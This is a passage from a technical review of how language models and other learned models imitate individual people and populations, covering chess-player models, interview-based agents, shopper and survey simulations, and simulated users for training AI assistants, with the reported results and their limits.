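|---|---|---|
| Action log | Which road she took each day | The roads she considered and what she believed about them |
| Corrected rollouts | What she says she would do in situations the model reached | Whether she would really do it |
| Interview or questionnaire | Her reasons, beliefs and attitudes, as she describes them | Habits she doesn't notice, and how much her choices vary |
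| Personal writing | What she chooses to write about, and how | Whatever she finds too dull or too private to mention |
| Published averages | How many people like her take each road | Who those people are, and which of their choices go together |
| Market prices | How bettors as a whole react to news | Who they are, and why each of them bet |

An action log rarely includes the options a person had. If a commuter took route A on some mornings because route B was closed, and the log doesn't include the closures, a model will treat those trips as evidence that she prefers A. Action logs also leave out what people believe. Before the London Underground strike, travel records couldn't show whether commuters disliked the other routes or just didn't know how good they were. An interview could have helped, because a commuter who says her usual route is the fastest reveals what she believes, even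 if she is mistaken.

One answer per person can't show how much that person's choices vary. For example, drivers in two towns might choose route A on 70% of mornings overall. In the first town, every driver has a 70% chance of choosing A each morning, regardless of earlier choices. In the second, 70% of drivers always choose A and the rest never do. A survey about a single morning would find 70% choosing A in both towns. A survey about two mornings would find that 58% of drivers in the first town took the same route twice, compared with all of them in the second.

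### More people, more mornings or more kinds of situation

Suppose drivers take A on 70% of mornings on average, but this share varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A single recorded choice then has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Differences between drivers account for 0.04 of this, and each driver's own variation for the other 0.17. If a researcher records N drivers for M mornings each, the estimate of the overall average has a variance of

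0.04/N + 0.17/(NM).

To estimate one driver's share, the researcher can combine her own record with the overall average. The best weight for her own record is

M / (M + 0.17/0.04) = M / (M + 4.25),

which is 19% after one morning and 96% after a hundred. The table shows the typical errors, in percentage points, for three ways of recording 1,000 mornings.

| Recorded mornings | Overall average | One driver, from her record alone | One driver, combined with the average |
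|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drivers, 1 morning each | 1.4 | 41 | 18 |
| 100 drivers, 10 mornings each | 2.4 | 13 | 11 |
| 10 drivers, 100 mornings each | 6.5 | 4 | 4 |

Data from more drivers makes the average more accurate, while data from more mornings per driver makes the individual estimates more accurate. Data from other drivers helps most in estimating one driver's behaviour when that driver's own record is short.

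These designs help to predict what drivers will do after a toll is introduced only if some of the recorded mornings had a toll. Such predictions need data from more kinds of situation, which may be why adding participants to the same Psych-101 experiments brought smaller and smaller gains. Likewise, half an hour of human driving was enough for an anchor policy only because the simulator supplied many thousands of different scenes.

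### Modelling one chess player

Chess is a good way to measure how much data a model needs to imitate one person, because some players have thousands of games online. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that retrained a Maia model on a single player's games. The retrained model needed about 5,000 games to imitate the player better than the original model did, and with 1,000 games it did worse than the original. Playing 5,000 games takes around 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of players on Lichess have played that many.

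Maia4All needs about 20 games from a new player. It starts from Maia-2, which has one list of numbers for each of 11 rating bands and predicts different moves depending on which list it receives. Maia4All first selects frequent players from every band and gives each a separate list, which begins as a copy of the band's list. Training then adjusts these lists and the rest of the network to fit those players' moves, so the network learns to respond to differences between individuals.

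A second network learns to recognise the known players from their moves. It uses a new player's 20 games to estimate how closely she resembles each known player, and her list starts as a weighted average of the closest matches' lists. For example, if two players get weights of 60% and 40%, each number in her list starts at 0.6 times the first player's number plus 0.4 times the second's. Training then adjusts her list to fit her games and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. This is like combining a driver's short record with the average, except that the average here comes from the players most like the new player.

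| Moves matched for new players | With 20 games | With 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, not adapted | 51.46% | 51.46% |
| Maia-2, adapted directly | 51.89% | 51.95% |
| Maia4All, starting from the player's rating | 52.49% | 53.08% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar players | 53.22% | 53.65% |

The test covered 110 players and 2,048 positions from each, so the improvement is too large to be sampling noise. But 1.76 percentage points is only one more correct prediction in about 57 moves, or less than one per game. A better model of players in general can bring a larger gain. Maia-3, for example, beat Maia-2 by about five points on a different set of games. The noise ceiling for a single player is unknown.

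Before it can use the new player's 20 games, Maia4All needs long histories from the known players, up to about 2,500 games each. The comparison with 5,000 games is also approximate, because Tang and colleagues did not run the earlier method on their own test players.

Twenty games help identify a chess player much more than they help predict her next move. From that many games, the system picked the right player out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy. Identification is easier because small differences add up over many moves. Maia-2 typically gives a new player's actual move a probability of 22.1%, and Maia4All raises this to 23.3%. The increase barely affects the prediction of a single move, but over 800 moves it makes the whole record about e⁴² times as probable.

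Stronger players seem harder to tell apart. With 2,500 games from each player, the version of Maia4All that starts from a player's rating gained 2.2 points for players rated up to 1600 but only 1.1 for those above 2000. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, trained a separate model for each of ten grandmasters, using about 1,200 to 11,000 games per player. They note that individual style is difficult to isolate at this level because all the players have a broad repertoire and often choose the same very accurate moves.

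### Agents built from interviews

An interview can cover someone's politics and family life, which a chess record reveals little about. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, about topics ranging from their life stories to their views on policing. To simulate a participant, they put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person, without training it further.

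The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. On average, they repeated 81.25% of their own answers, and the agents matched 68.85% of the first set. This gives

68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85.

Dividing an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency makes the scores easier to compare. An agent that matches 60% of someone's answers has done well if the person repeats only 65% of them when asked again (a ratio of 0.92), and less well if the person repeats 90% (0.67). Agents given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology had a ratio of 0.71.

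Random guessing would score 0.33 on this ratio, because it would match 27% of answers. The ratio can also exceed 1. The 70/30 commuter repeats her own choice 58% of the time, and always predicting A matches 70% of her choices, so that prediction scores 70/58 = 1.21 even though it reproduces none of her variation.

Park and colleagues also gave the agents other kinds of information. The table shows the ratios for the survey and for a personality test. For the personality test, the ratio uses correlations instead of matching answers.

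| What the agent knows about the person | Survey | Personality test |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| A short self-description | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Other survey and game answers | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Interview | 0.85 | 0.80 |

They concluded that interviews give a language model more information about a person than surveys do, although they tested the agents in the third row on only 100 participants. The facts in an interview seem to matter more than its wording, since agents that received only a bullet-point summary had a ratio of 0.83 on the survey.

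More of the same interview brings little. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the ratio fell only from 0.85 to 0.79.

The extra information also helped less with behaviour than with opinions. When the participants played economic games for real money, agents given their interviews did not predict their choices significantly more accurately than agents given their demographic details. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the 85% result the strongest evidence so far that a model can resemble a particular person, but notes that it covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. The result doesn't show whether the agent could pass for the participant in conversation with people who know her well, or stay accurate as she changes over the years.

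### A shopper's profile

*Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether knowing about a person helps to predict what she does, in this case when shopping online. It used 527 shopping sessions from 49 people who had also completed surveys and interviews. Each shopper's profile described her demographics, personality and shopping preferences. A 7-billion-parameter model received the profile, the pages visited and the actions so far, and predicted the next action. The researchers trained it first on recorded actions and then with GRPO, rewarding exactly correct predictions.

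| | With the profile | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Next action exactly right | 39.58% | 37.80% |
| Type of action (F1 score) | 78.50 | 66.67 |
| Whether the session ends in a purchase (F1 score) | 79.45 | 59.73 |

The profile added less than two points to exact accuracy but almost 20 to the score for how a session ends. This is plausible because the next click depends heavily on the page the shopper sees, while her decision to buy may depend more on her habits and how careful she is with money.

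Accuracy dropped when the researchers shuffled the profiles between shoppers, so the model was using them. But it may have used them just to identify each shopper. With only 49 shoppers, a model could learn that the person with a particular profile usually buys, without learning how the details in the profile relate to buying. That would help it predict new sessions from the same shopper but not from new shoppers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the model on people who weren't in the training data.

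The model also had to learn how to use a profile. *OPeRA* (2025), which introduced this dataset, tested DeepSeek-R1 without training it on the shoppers' actions. DeepSeek-R1 predicted 14.75% of next actions exactly with the profile and 15.52% without it.

### Combining personal records with published averages

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, combined several kinds of data to train a model called Chiron. They started from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and trained it on three tasks at once:

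- *Measuring traits.* The model reads someone's questionnaire answers or personal writing and estimates scores for traits such as anxiety. There are 109 traits in all, and the loss is the squared difference from the reference score.
- *Predicting one person's answers.* The model sees some of a person's answers or writing and predicts answers that the researchers withheld. The loss is the negative log-likelihood.
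- *Matching a population.* The model reads the description of an experiment and answers as its participants would. The loss is again the negative log-likelihood, but the participants are invented.

Much of the personal writing came from blogs, which have no answers to predict. A language model therefore extracted statements about each author's habits and interests, held back a quarter of them and turned those into multiple-choice questions. For instance, Chiron might have to predict from a blogger's other habits whether that person prefers reading alone or playing team sports at weekends.

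Across 29 sets of questions, Chiron predicted individuals' answers with an average accuracy of 0.504, compared with 0.393–0.418 for frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The table also includes the original Qwen model for comparison.

| | Chiron | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 sets | 0.504 | 0.382–0.418 |
| 25 sets used in prediction training, new people | 0.522 | 0.389–0.425 |
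| 4 sets left out of prediction training | 0.391 | 0.312–0.370 |

Chiron's lead over the best comparison model shrinks from about ten points on familiar questionnaires to two on the other four. Even those four were not entirely new, since the trait-measuring task used data from at least three of them. A model can also learn a questionnaire's typical answers without knowing anything about the person. Ziaei found that predicting the most common answer can be as accurate as GPT-4o, which suggests that it would be useful to compare Chiron with that method too.

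Of the 29 sets, 23 are questionnaires and surveys, and the other six ask about people's writing, such as which mental-health condition an author reports. The results therefore concern what people say about themselves and give little evidence about whether Chiron could predict what they do, although Ye and colleagues describe the task as predicting individual behaviour. Chiron also treats a person's records as if they all came from one moment, so it can't distinguish a lasting trait from the effects of a bad week.

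### Respondents who never existed

Journals usually publish the averages of an experiment but not each participant's answers, so Ye and colleagues used invented participants. They began with answers written by several language models, then changed as few as possible until the number of respondents, the averages, the spread and the effects of the experiment closely matched the published figures. Chiron trained on the results of 63 studies reconstructed in this way.

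It learned to produce a realistic spread of answers. In 15 other studies, its average error in the size of an experimental effect was 0.224 standard deviations, compared with 1.254–3.895 for the frontier models. The frontier models' answers were too similar to one another, which made effects look too large, because an effect's size is the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them.

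But Chiron can't learn from this task which person gives which answer, because all the invented participants in one condition of an experiment share the same prompt.

Averages also don't show which answers go together. Suppose half of a town supports a toll and half supports a new bridge. The same half may support both, or one half may support only the toll and the other only the bridge. Averages can limit the possible combinations. If 90% support the toll and 80% support the bridge, at least 70% must support both. Within those limits, the combinations that Chiron learns from depend partly on the language models that wrote the original answers.

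Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem on American survey data. For each real respondent, they found the simulated one whose answers to 100 questions were most similar. They took the distance within which 95% of real respondents had a match and divided it by the same distance between real people and their nearest real neighbours. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people resemble real ones as closely as another sample of real people would.

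| Source of the simulated respondents | Ratio on the World Values Survey |
|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 |
| The same models, adjusted to match the answers to each question | 1.13–1.15 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human frequencies | 1.16 |
| A statistical model that also includes links between pairs of questions | 1.04 |

Even after the adjustment, some real people had no close counterpart among the simulated ones. The two statistical methods had an advantage, because the researchers fitted them to the same respondents used in the test. Still, the third row shows that a simulated population can match the real population's overall answers to each question without matching the individual people in it.

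Averages are more useful for describing groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that needs no interviews or individual training records. On held-out questions from familiar kinds of survey, about 4.5% of its answers would have to change to match a group's real distribution. The figure is 5.6% for a forecast that uses the national result for every group, and 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. The system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time. Its forecasts can help someone plan a campaign for older voters, but all older voters with the same description get the same forecast.

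### Learning from market prices

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. In *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used these prices to train macro2mind, a 4-billion-parameter model. Given a question, its recent prices and related news, the model describes three groups of people whose confidence in the event rises and three whose confidence falls, including their goals, earlier beliefs and reactions. It then describes how the groups might influence one another and forecasts the next price.

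GRPO rewards the model for using the right format, predicting the direction of the price change, and forecasting the price accurately. The accuracy reward is exp(−|forecast − actual price|). If a price rises from 0.40 to 0.50, a forecast of 0.45 has the right direction and gets an accuracy reward of exp(−0.05) ≈ 0.95. The reward doesn't depend on the explanation, so it is the same whether the model attributes the rise to young voters or to professional traders.

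The choice of training examples partly makes up for this. From time to time, the program shows the model the actual price and prompts it to name the groups that caused the change. The model then forecasts again with those names as a hint. If the hint improves the forecast, the program uses that example more often. However, the groups in the hint are also the model's guesses.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the model on individuals without training it on their answers. The table includes the original model, a version trained on prices without the group descriptions, and the original model with examples of each person's past behaviour in its prompt.

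| Test | Original model | Prices only | macro2mind | Original model with past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the person's real comment (0–100) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Correlation with her ratings of how well answers represent her views | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Which of two replies she rated higher | 62.4% | 53.9% | 63.3% | 63.6% |
| Which of up to four replies she preferred | 38.9% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 42.9% |

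Training the model to forecast market prices made it worse on three of the four tests, unless the training also included the groups and the selection of examples. With both, macro2mind did better than the original model on every test, though its comments still had very little in common with what people wrote. Adding a person's past behaviour to the original model's prompt worked slightly better than training on market prices for predicting which replies that person preferred.

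The prices contain no information about any of these people. All of macro2mind's information about a particular person comes from the profile or history in its prompt, and it can learn from the prices only how people tend to react to news. Those tendencies may not apply to everyone, since bettors are not a random sample of the public and those who bet more have more influence on the price. Zhao and colleagues caution that a model can fit totals well without being valid for individuals.

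They also used macro2mind to write training data for another model, which then predicted survey answers from 100 new people. This data raised the second model's accuracy from 44.5% to 60.0%, while data written by the original model raised it only to 46.8%. But the prompts for writing the data included how often real participants had chosen each answer in similar questions, so the 60.0% depended on survey data as well as market prices. Both data-writing models were given these frequencies, so the frequencies can't explain the difference by themselves, but macro2mind may have been better at following them.

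## Using learned models in place of people

A model that predicts people well on average can still be a bad substitute for them when another program trains against it. Suppose a company tests 1,000 sales messages on a simulated customer. Real customers buy 10% of the time, whatever the message. The simulated customer does the same for 999 of the messages, but buys 90% of the time after one odd message. Its average error across the messages is less than a tenth of a percentage point. A program trained on it by reinforcement learning will still learn to send the odd message every time, because that message earns the most reward, and the company will expect 90% of real customers to buy when only 10% will.

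Small errors cause the same problem. If the model's estimates scatter around the true 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest estimate for any message will be about 6.5 points too high. Picking the option with the highest estimate favours overestimates, and the overestimate grows with the number of options a program can try. Tests on recorded behaviour rarely reveal this, because the program searches for situations that the record doesn't contain.

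Lin and Tomlin (2025) apply this argument to language models in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*. Suppose a tutor trains with a simulated student who understands every explanation immediately. All explanations then earn the same reward, so the reward can't teach the tutor which ones help a confused beginner. Likewise, training with a simulated patient who volunteers every symptom doesn't reward a simulated doctor for asking good questions. Some simulators, such as Turing-RL's, write replies that pass for a person's, but they have done so only in conversations that people actually had.

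### Cooking with a cloned partner

Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together, was an early test of this problem. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that an agent that expects perfect play from an opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes, but one that expects perfect play from a partner can lose badly. In the paper's examples, the agent facing an opponent expects 3 points and gets 7, while the agent with a partner expects 8 and gets 1.

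Researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchen layouts and used half to train a clone, a model that imitates the players. They used the other half to train a separate clone to stand in for a person in tests. Some agents practised with the first clone, while others practised with copies of themselves or in a population of three agents. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test clone. Agents that had practised with the first clone did better with the test clone.

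Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with a clone scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. Overall, its advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01). However, Carroll and colleagues had left out 41 games, including some in which the person did nothing or seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the p-value for the advantage over self-play was slightly above the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

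In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots, so they stood waiting for soup from that pot while the person filled the other. In another, they moved as if everyone would walk round the counter in the same direction, and kept bumping into people who didn't.

In most kitchens, an agent that trained only with a competent clone let it do the cooking and never learned to play well. Carroll and colleagues therefore began training with self-play and gradually brought in the clone. They also tried a planning program that chose its moves by predicting exactly what the first clone would do. When this program played with the test clone, the two often repeated the same moves until time ran out, even though both clones had learned from the same group of people. Neither partner's choices had any randomness in this test, which made such loops more likely.

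### Human partners or varied partners

The clone behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so it led its partner into a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this variety, rather than the clone's likeness to people, explained the improvement. They thought it unlikely, but later work suggests that variety explains a good deal of the improvement.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved copies of each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent with all 96 copies as partners. In games with 114 people, it delivered more soup than an agent trained with a clone of human players, and people narrowly preferred it. When the less skilled partners were left out of training, the new agent's deliveries with a clone of human players fell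 from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

The clone-trained agent again beat self-play, replicating this part of the original result. The comparison was also somewhat unfavourable to human data, because Strouse and colleagues collected only five human games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues did.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of unfamiliar situations. They trained ten agents separately by self-play, then had them play with one another. They repeated the training with starting positions taken from games between different agents, but each agent still practised only with itself. The table gives average scores for the three kitchens where ordinary self-play agents had trouble with new partners.

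| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with itself | With the others | Varied starts: with itself | With the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The agents couldn't agree on shared habits, so most of the improvement must come from knowing what to do in more situations. These tests didn't involve people, but they show that failing with a new partner doesn't necessarily mean the two have incompatible conventions. *OvercookedV2* also introduces kitchens where players can't see everything and wider experience alone isn't enough. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) uses these newer kitchens to argue that coding agents can write programs that work with unfamiliar partners, even when told to maximise only the self-play score.

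A varied group of practice partners can still lack some human behaviours. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. An agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its practice partners had differed in skill and habits, but they had all trained to get the highest score.

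Human data can supply this kind of variety if the model preserves it. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, argue that a single clone captures only some of the ways people play. Their model gives each partner a list of numbers representing a style of play, and drawing a new list produces a new partner. Agents trained with these partners did better in games with real people than agents trained with earlier methods. Unlike Strouse and colleagues, Liang, Chen and colleagues also found human data highly effective, especially in a more complex kitchen.

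### Training an assistant on simulated users

The same question arises for AI assistants, which developers increasingly train on conversations with simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant in the same way, changing only the user simulator.

In each training conversation, the simulator received a goal hidden from the assistant, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. The simulator and the assistant each sent up to five messages. Two judge models, which were also given the goal, then scored the whole conversation, and GRPO made high-scoring behaviour more likely.

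The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. A second version took its opening message from a real conversation, and a third received descriptions of personality traits, such as impatience. The *fitted simulator* started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, but Suh and colleagues trained it on the users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models.

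In the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants. After each message, they chose the better of the two replies, and the conversation continued from there. Every participant completed at least five turns.

| Comparison | Share won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-player, against the starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
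| Trained with the fitted simulator, against the starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player therefore produced no detectable improvement for people, while training with the fitted simulator produced a modest one.

Suh and colleagues compared more simulators on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. Each task comes with a checklist for judging the reply. The starting assistant met 51.1% of the checklist items.

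| Simulator used in training | Parameters | Wins against the starting assistant | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 14 billion | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 14 billion | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player with personalities | 14 billion | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| The same, using a newer model | 14 billion | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| The same, using a larger newer model | 32 billion | 63.3% | 59.2% |
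| Fitted simulator | 7 billion | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Fitted simulator | 14 billion | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Fitted simulator | 32 billion | 75.0% | 64.8% |

A larger or newer role-player didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but the largest fitted simulator produced a clearly better assistant than the two smaller ones did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person. A larger fitted simulator does predict real users' messages better.

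WildBench may favour the fitted simulator because both draw on WildChat, although on separate conversations. The human test avoids this problem but covers only writing. In WildBench's creative writing category, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator led the one trained with the simplest role-player by 12.9 points, its largest lead in any category. The two didn't differ significantly in mathematics or coding, so people might notice less of a difference on those tasks.

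### Switching the simulator

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with the other simulators to find out how much it had adapted to the one it practised with. For these tests, they fitted an additional simulator to conversations from a different period and with different assistants. The scores are the judges' ratings out of 100.

| Simulator used in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fitted simulator |
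|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fitted to other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when the role-player is the test partner. The assistant trained with the role-player falls about ten points behind the other when tested with either fitted simulator. A developer who tested it only with the role-player would see a 20-point improvement and miss this weakness.

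The lead also grew as conversations went on. When Suh and colleagues paired the fitted simulator with the assistant whose role-player had used real opening messages, that assistant fell further behind with each turn. Later messages took it further from the conversations it had practised, which resembles the way a clone's errors accumulate.

The judges seem to account for part of the inflation in the scores. Even with the fitted simulators, the assistant trained with the role-player scored 12 points higher than the starting assistant, yet people didn't prefer it. But the judges can't explain the difference between the trained assistants, because all of them had the same judges in training.

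As in Overcooked, variety could account for part of the benefit, since real users' messages vary more than a role-player's. The personality descriptions also added variety, but the assistant trained with the fitted simulator still won 58.5% of WildBench comparisons against the one trained with those personalities. So telling a role-player to behave in different ways didn't teach the assistant everything it could learn from real users' messages.

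### Politeness, patience and memory

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured some of these differences. They gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, all with the same AI agent. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a similar comparison.

| Share of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
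|---|---|---|
| Polite, Zhou and colleagues | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Polite, *Lost in Simulation* | 19.9% | 39.2% |
| Contain a question, *Lost in Simulation* | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Short, Zhou and colleagues | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Express uncertainty, Zhou and colleagues | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Try a different approach, Zhou and colleagues | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulated figures from Zhou and colleagues are for GPT-4o. The last row relates to patience. A real customer whose request fails may complain that the rule is ridiculous, while a simulated one is more likely to offer an email address instead. The measure is crude because it looks for certain words and phrases in all of a user's messages, not only those sent after the agent makes a mistake. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also found simulated users more polite and emotionally controlled than real ones, and less likely to blame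 anyone.

These habits can make an agent look better than it is. The tested agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Simulated users also rated their experience too favourably. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the rating scale. If a developer uses such ratings as a reward, training will do little to correct the behaviour that annoys real customers.

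The benchmark's automatic check isn't a good replacement for those ratings. It marks a task as done only if the company's database ends up in the expected state. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes.

Telling a model to behave more like a person doesn't easily fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0, and different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

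Fitting a model to people didn't guarantee success either. UserLM-8B, which its developers trained on WildChat users much as Suh and colleagues trained their simulator, scored only 62.0. It gave out nearly twice as many names, order numbers and similar details per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates with such models to difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions. The result is compatible with Suh and colleagues' findings, because their simulator was larger and had open-ended conversations like those it had learned from. But it suggests that a simulator fitted to one kind of conversation may not work for another.

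The human figures don't apply to every person or situation. The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were playing customers, and someone who had really lost money on a flight might be less patient. In *Lost in Simulation*, Nigerian participants asked a question in 4.3% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for all participants.

Models also differ from people in memory. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared the two on ten memory tasks and found that models generally remembered far more, even when told to imitate a person with limited memory. A model's results were closer to people's when it had to summarise everything it had read into four slots, roughly the number of items people can keep in mind. The same study used simulated learners' mistakes on comprehension questions to decide how to present information to people. This worked better when the simulated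 learners had more human-like memory, which supports Lin and Tomlin's concern about students who learn too easily.

### When models of two people meet

Researchers can also predict how two people would interact by having models of them interact, with each model responding to situations the other creates. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) tested this with models of eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna trained a general model without any of their games, then adapted it to each player using only that player's games against opponents outside the group. The test used the 1,609 games that the eight had played against one another, which covered all 28 pairs.

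The general model has the same design as Maia-3 and represents a player's rating as a list of 128 numbers. Hanna adapted it in two ways. *Policy-level personalisation* replaces the rating list with one fitted to the player. *Candidate-level personalisation* takes the general model's five most probable moves and adjusts their probabilities according to the player's style. Hanna combined the two after seeing their separate results.

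The models played 10,000 games for each pair and method. Hanna compared these with the real games using *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. It is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for frequencies with no overlap. For example, if the real results are 30% wins, 50% draws and 20% losses, and the simulated ones are 40%, 40% and 20%, the distance is 0.10.

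| Model used for both players | Distance for openings | Distance for results |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Policy-level personalisation | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Candidate-level personalisation | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Both combined | 0.44 | 0.15 |

Candidate-level personalisation made the openings much more realistic but had no effect on the results. Policy-level personalisation improved the results slightly and the openings hardly at all.

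Hanna didn't test why, but the two methods change different things. The first few moves determine the opening, and several moves are about equally good then. Players have favourites among them, which they also play against outsiders, so adjusting the probabilities of five likely moves is enough to reproduce much of a player's choice of openings. But choosing one good move over another hardly affects who wins. The result depends more on how well each player finds good moves throughout the game. Policy-level personalisation is more likely to affect that skill because it changes the input that represents playing strength.

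Other features of the simulation probably made the results harder to reproduce. Before each move, the program used the chess engine Stockfish to make weak moves less likely. It multiplied a move's weight by e⁻², or about 0.14, if the move was worse than the best candidate by the value of a pawn. Every player received the same adjustment, which may have hidden differences in how often they make mistakes. The models also never resigned or agreed to a draw, although real players do both.

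To check whether the improvement came from modelling the right individuals, Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight personal models to the players. With candidate-level personalisation, the correct assignment matched the real openings better than any other. In matching the real results, the correct assignment ranked 143rd with policy-level personalisation and 8,096th with candidate-level.

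The size of the improvement in openings is less certain because each pair has only 25 to 131 real games. A sample that small would differ noticeably even from a perfect model's games. Hanna estimated that sampling alone would produce a distance of 0.38 for the general model's openings but only 0.32 for the candidate-level models' openings. This difference could account for about half of the improvement.

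Almost none of this would have been visible in average prediction scores. Both methods raised the typical probability assigned to a player's actual move by less than 1%. A game has only a few opening decisions, so even a large improvement in predicting them barely changes an average over all moves.

### The direction, size and spread of an effect

Simulated participants could also help researchers predict an experiment's result before running it. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ashokkumar and colleagues studied such predictions for social science experiments. Ye and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that simulations greatly exaggerate the size of effects. They add that simulations often get the direction of effects right, but that the simulated participants' answers vary too little.

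Suppose an experiment tests whether a message increases support for a toll, and participants rate their support from 1 to 7. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the average ratings with and without the message, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

| | Average without the message | Average with it | Standard deviation | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
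| Simulated participants | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

The simulation matches both averages exactly, but its effect size is four times too large because its answers are too similar to one another. A test that checks only whether support rises or falls would miss this error.

Too little variation can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose the message has no effect on people, but a quirk of the model raises its average answer by 0.15. With 100 participants per group, a difference that small could easily arise by chance among people, but it would be statistically significant among simulated participants because their answers vary so little. Generating more simulated participants would make the false result look more certain.

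Chiron, which trained on answers with a human-like spread, avoided much of this exaggeration and got the direction right in 90.5% of comparisons.

How much accuracy a researcher needs depends on the purpose. If a simulation makes every effect exactly three times too large, it still ranks a set of messages perfectly, and its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the real effects. That is enough for choosing which message to test, but not for deciding how many people to recruit. Detecting a true effect of 0.2 with the usual 80% probability takes about 393 people per group. If the simulation predicts 0.6, the researcher will recruit only 44 per group, which gives about a 15% chance of detecting the real effect.
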